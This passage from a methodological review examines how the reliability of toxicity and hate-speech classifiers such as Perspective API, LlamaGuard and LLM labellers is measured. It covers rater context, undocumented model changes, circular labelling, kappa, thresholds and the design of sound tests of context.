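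Only one of the five June posts was in English, which the Board mentions when it calls for better enforcement in other languages. That doesn't show that Meta is less accurate in those languages, because equal error rates would produce the same mix on average if four-fifths of all slur removals involved languages other than English.

To properly estimate how often it wrongly removes posts containing slurs, Meta would first need a random sample of those removals in each language. If about 10% of removals were wrong, it would need about 384 posts per language to estimate the rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. It would also need a separate sample of posts it left up, to find the abuse it missed.

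Meta already has people label samples of its enforcement decisions, sometimes with two people per sample and a third to settle disagreements. For slurs, their labels would depend on what they can see. If they saw only the second image of the Argentine poem and followed the same instructions as the original reviewers, they would label the removal as correct.

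## How far the scores and labels can be trusted

Most studies of context compare a system's verdicts with a score or a human label, but the program or person who supplied it often judged a sentence without the surrounding text. These studies can therefore go wrong in the same way as an audit that shows its reviewers only part of a post.

### What Perspective API measured

Many of these scores came from Perspective API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 after collaborating with Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia. The service was free and fast, eventually covered 18 languages, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

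Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, it was one of the systems being tested. Another 140 used it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't get the full text of 57 candidates.

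Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no help with moving to a replacement.

Under Jigsaw's definition, a toxic comment must be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave the conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, either condition is enough under the instructions for human raters. A rater may find a slur between friends rude even though neither friend would leave over it, and so could label the message toxic when it doesn't meet the definition.

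The raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it answered, as Xenos and colleagues point out. A 2019 Google technical description of the service includes fields for an article and a parent comment, but no information about whether the models used them. A model trained on labels made without the parent comment would have been unlikely to learn to use it.

Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit that may have affected earlier tests of context. Xenos and colleagues joined each comment to its parent before sending the text to Perspective, and the pairs averaged about 125 words, which is usually well over 501 characters. If the limit already applied in 2021, Perspective did not score the end of many of these pairs.

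Even the meaning of the score is uncertain. A discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub quotes Perspective's documentation as saying that a score of 0.8 means "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw instead normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. A score of 0.8 would then mean odds of 4 to 1 in that collection, and for any other collection

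odds of toxic = 4 × (share of toxic comments / share of harmless comments).

Raters called 7.6% of the comments in the Civil Comments news data toxic. At that rate, the odds that a comment with a score of 0.8 is toxic are 0.33, or a probability of about 25%. A researcher who reads 0.8 as "probably toxic" could therefore be wrong about most comments with that score.

### Claims that went further than the tool

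Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without acknowledging that these are different things. Hartmann and colleagues describe this practice but don't count how many of the 241 papers do it. They cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 for incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. They also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

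Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a number. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text. Perspective classified 21,744 of the openings as toxic in 2020 and 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46%, although the openings themselves had not changed. (The paper gives 49%, apparently from rounded figures.)

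The retraining also altered comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had kept the scores each model's output received when the model was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models, 13 models' results changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

An experiment on context could go wrong in the same way. If a researcher scored plain insults in 2020 and quoted insults in 2023, the quoted ones might score lower only because of the update. HateCheck avoided this by scoring all its cases with the December 2020 version, but its Perspective results apply only to that version.

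Nobody will be able to score new sentences with Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of its scores. Between May and August 2026 they ran 77 collections through the tool and published scores for 5.9 million texts, including all 3,728 HateCheck cases. Anyone can use these scores to check whether Perspective still flagged nearly every negated hateful sentence in its last year.

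### When one tool labels, filters and grades

Developers have used Perspective to remove flagged text from training data, used its scores as training labels, and used it to grade finished language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the same errors then go unnoticed at every stage.

Suppose a collection has 50 attacks that contain a slur and 50 news reports that quote one. A context-blind classifier labels all 100 harmful. A developer trains two systems and grades them against that classifier's labels. The first system flags everything. The second has learned to recognise quotation, so it flags 45 of the attacks and only 5 of the reports.

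| Invented system | Accuracy according to the classifier | Accuracy according to people who read the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every slur | 100% | 50% |
| Recognises most quotations | 50% | 90% |

The classifier's labels reverse the ranking of the two systems. Every report that the second system correctly leaves alone counts as a miss, so the developer would choose the first system and might try to correct the second by training it further on the same labels.

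If the classifier filters news reports that quote slurs out of the training data, the new model has fewer examples of quoted slurs to learn from. Grading the model with the same classifier won't reveal this gap, because the classifier treats quoted slurs as harmful.

Hartmann and colleagues cite DExperts, a method for making language models less toxic, as a case where Perspective both supplied labels and scored the result. They acknowledge that their evidence for the wider loop is qualitative, and they don't estimate how much worse the loop made any model. The probes that Waldis and colleagues trained on Perspective's scores have a milder form of the problem.

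### Why good overall agreement isn't enough

Language models are now replacing Perspective as labellers. Researchers usually check a new labeller by measuring how well it agrees with people, often using kappa. But a single kappa for a whole collection can't show whether errors are more common in some contexts than others.

In this invented example, people judge 30% of posts harmful, both among those with quotation marks and those without. Both labellers correctly flag 80% of the harmful posts.

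| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged, no quotation marks | 20% | 10% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged, quotation marks | 20% | 30% |
| All posts flagged, no quotation marks | 38% | 31% |
| All posts flagged, quotation marks | 38% | 45% |
| Kappa, if half the posts have quotation marks | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A study using labeller B would report that posts with quotation marks are harmful far more often than posts without them, although people found no difference. Labeller A makes as many mistakes, but they are spread evenly across both groups and create no false pattern. If a real difference existed, evenly spread errors would make it look smaller without reversing it, as long as the labeller flags harmful posts more often than harmless ones.

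*"You" Is Not Toxic* proves a general version of this. In one real case, Claude Haiku over-flags "you", which makes toxicity appear to rise deeper in a thread. Rewriting "you" in the third person in 24,116 comments removed 67% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the human one.

A higher kappa did not mean that a model matched the trend in the human ratings. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as people did, its kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Google's Gemma 3. But Haiku's toxicity rate still rose with depth, while Gemma's fell, as the human raters' did.

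One proposed remedy is to have people label a sample of comments chosen with known probabilities, then use those labels to correct the model's figures. In simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. The correction works only if the human labels are a suitable standard. The raters in this collection saw each comment alone and found no rise. However, raters who later judged 9,903 of the replies with the parent visible also found none.

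### What a majority vote discards

Human labels avoid circular grading, but people disagree about offensive words. Krippendorff's alpha for the HateWiC ratings was 0.45. In *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these ratings to find out why people disagreed. They noted whether each rating matched the majority, then looked for features that predicted dissent.

They measured the strength of each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The trait a word described, such as ethnicity or profession, had a V of 0.07, the identity of the rater had 0.14, and the two combined had 0.29. For example, people who rarely called anything hateful often dissented on words about appearance or social class, while dissent on words about family and social ties was more common among people who called many things hateful.

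Hoeken and colleagues conclude that disagreement depends on which rater is judging which kind of trait. Their V of 0.29 overstates this combined effect, because V tends to rise with the number of combinations. With 48 raters and 13 kinds of trait, there were up to 624 combinations, averaging about 19 ratings each, and chance alone would produce a V of roughly 0.2. The combined effect is statistically significant, but it isn't twice as important as the rater's identity.

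The researchers also trained encoder classifiers to predict individual ratings. The best text-only classifier was right 70.0% of the time, but it necessarily gave the same answer for all three raters. Giving it the rater's identity as well made it reproduce much more of the human pattern of disagreement, although accuracy barely reflected this change, rising only to 70.4%.

A majority vote gives a 2–1 split the same label as a unanimous verdict, which can hide an effect of context. If a frame persuades one of three raters that a slur is harmless, the vote goes from 3–0 to 2–1 and the label stays "hateful". This may be one reason why Xenos and colleagues found that the parent comment rarely changed the majority label, although the share of raters who said "toxic" changed for about a third of comments. Some of those shares had to change whatever the raters thought, because about ten people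 rated each comment alone and five rated it with the parent. One vote in ten gives a share of 10%, which a panel of five can't produce.

The vote also discards who was on each side. For *ModelCitizens*, 828 people rated posts about eight groups, with three ratings per post from members of the group and three from outsiders. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called more posts toxic overall, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. Some of the disagreement must be chance, since two panels of three from the same group would also disagree at times. But members' and outsiders' ratings differed significantly, so chance doesn't explain all of it.

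Group membership doesn't always make people more lenient. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ participants were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan. In *ModelCitizens*, outsiders judged posts about LGBTQ+ people more harshly than LGBTQ+ people did. The results are compatible because someone who is quick to spot abuse in general may also readily recognise a harmless remark about their own community.

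Some disagreement between raters is error. For example, one HateWiC rater marked "napoleon" as hateful in a sentence about eating a pastry. *ToxiREX* (2026) separates such errors from differences in perspective and from cases where two answers are both correct. Keeping every vote preserves the mistakes along with the real differences, so researchers still have to ask some raters for their reasons.

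Rating errors can also distort measurements of the effect of context. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), the same pool of raters judged tweets without context and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets. The majority label changed for 12% of the tweets. When the researchers looked for reasons for these changes, they found no particular role for context in 31% of cases. Some raters had misjudged the tweet the first time, some may have been misled by a toxic conversation the second time, and some tweets were unclear with or without context.

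### Turning one system's answer into another's

Researchers often have to convert a system's output into their own labels before they can score it. In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang counted LlamaGuard 3's "unsafe" as "derogatory". But a post can use a slur affectionately and still contain a threat or a sexual remark. If LlamaGuard 3 correctly labeled such a post "unsafe", the label would count as a mistake about the slur.

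This probably made little difference for LlamaGuard 3, because it put nearly all the posts it flagged in its hate category. WildGuard can't be checked the same way because it doesn't output a category. Its poor result is a good reason not to use it on social media posts, but weak evidence about how it handles slurs in the conversations it was built for.

Chance and Chang also had to convert the human labels, and they counted a post as derogatory when annotators saw neither pride nor camaraderie in it. A post that quotes a slur or discusses its history may be neither reclaimed nor derogatory, but under this rule a system that correctly treats it as harmless is scored as wrong.

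Researchers also have to choose the score at which a comment counts as toxic. Chance and Chang used a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective, while Pozzobon and colleagues used 0.5, so a comment that scores 0.6 would count as toxic only in the second study. Hartmann and colleagues found that many papers don't report their threshold.

One solution is to set each system's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of texts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* does this because, without the adjustment, Haiku flagged 22% of the news comments and Claude Sonnet 27%, compared with 7.6% for people. At the human rate, each model's false trend shrank to about a third of its original size. Most of Sonnet's improvement came from flagging fewer comments, while most of Haiku's came from changing the question to ask for a rating from 0 to 100 and use Perspective's definition of toxicity. Two studies of the same model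 can therefore disagree because they word the question differently, even if their flag rates are equal.

### What a sound test of context needs

A convincing test of whether a system takes context into account would meet six conditions:

- It places the same offensive words in matched frames, such as an assertion, a denial, a quotation and a condemnation.
- It repeats every frame with a neutral counterpart, to separate the effect on the slur from a general rise or fall in scores.
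- It controls for length. If a denial lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.60, but the same number of unrelated words lowers it to 0.70, only 0.10 of the fall comes from the denial.
- Its human raters see the same context as the system, including the speaker or the earlier messages where these matter.
- It reports separately how much harmful text the system misses and how much harmless text it flags.
- It uses fixed model versions and publishes the prompts and thresholds.

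Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed in early trials that raters shown several previous comments tended to ignore them all. They therefore showed only the parent comment and the discussion title, and asked whether the parent was more or less toxic than the reply, so that raters had to read the parent. A second panel should also rate the texts without context, to measure how often labels change by chance.

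The sixth condition is relevant to Chance and Chang's test of OpenAI's moderation service, which they used under the name "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI can change the model behind that name, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat the test. The table's last column shows how many of each study's systems other researchers can download and run unchanged.

| Study | Matched frames | Neutral counterparts | Length control | Labels made with context | Both error rates | Fixed versions |
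|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Partly | No | Partly | Within the sentence | Yes | Two of four |
| Gligorić and colleagues, on counterspeech | Partly | No | No | Replies assumed harmless | Yes | Some |
| Dorn and colleagues, on author identity | Speaker only | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Two of three |
| Xenos and colleagues | Parent shown or hidden | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, on long texts | No | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
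| *"You" Is Not Toxic* | Pronouns only | No | Yes | For some replies | Yes | Five of seven language models |

HateCheck is close to a full test of frames, but its negated sentences contain group names instead of slurs. Chen and colleagues added Wikipedia text to harmful requests and didn't need new labels, because the added text doesn't make a request harmless.

None of these studies uses neutral counterparts. The clearest use of them is in the Italian experiments on human readers, where Cepollaro and colleagues put slurs, neutral labels and insults into the same statements and reports. A researcher could run similar sentences through an open guard model and compare its scores with new human ratings. For denials and quotations, the test would need only short texts and a few hundred raters. Reclaimed use would be more expensive to test, because the raters would have to include enough members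 of each targeted group to show where those members disagree.
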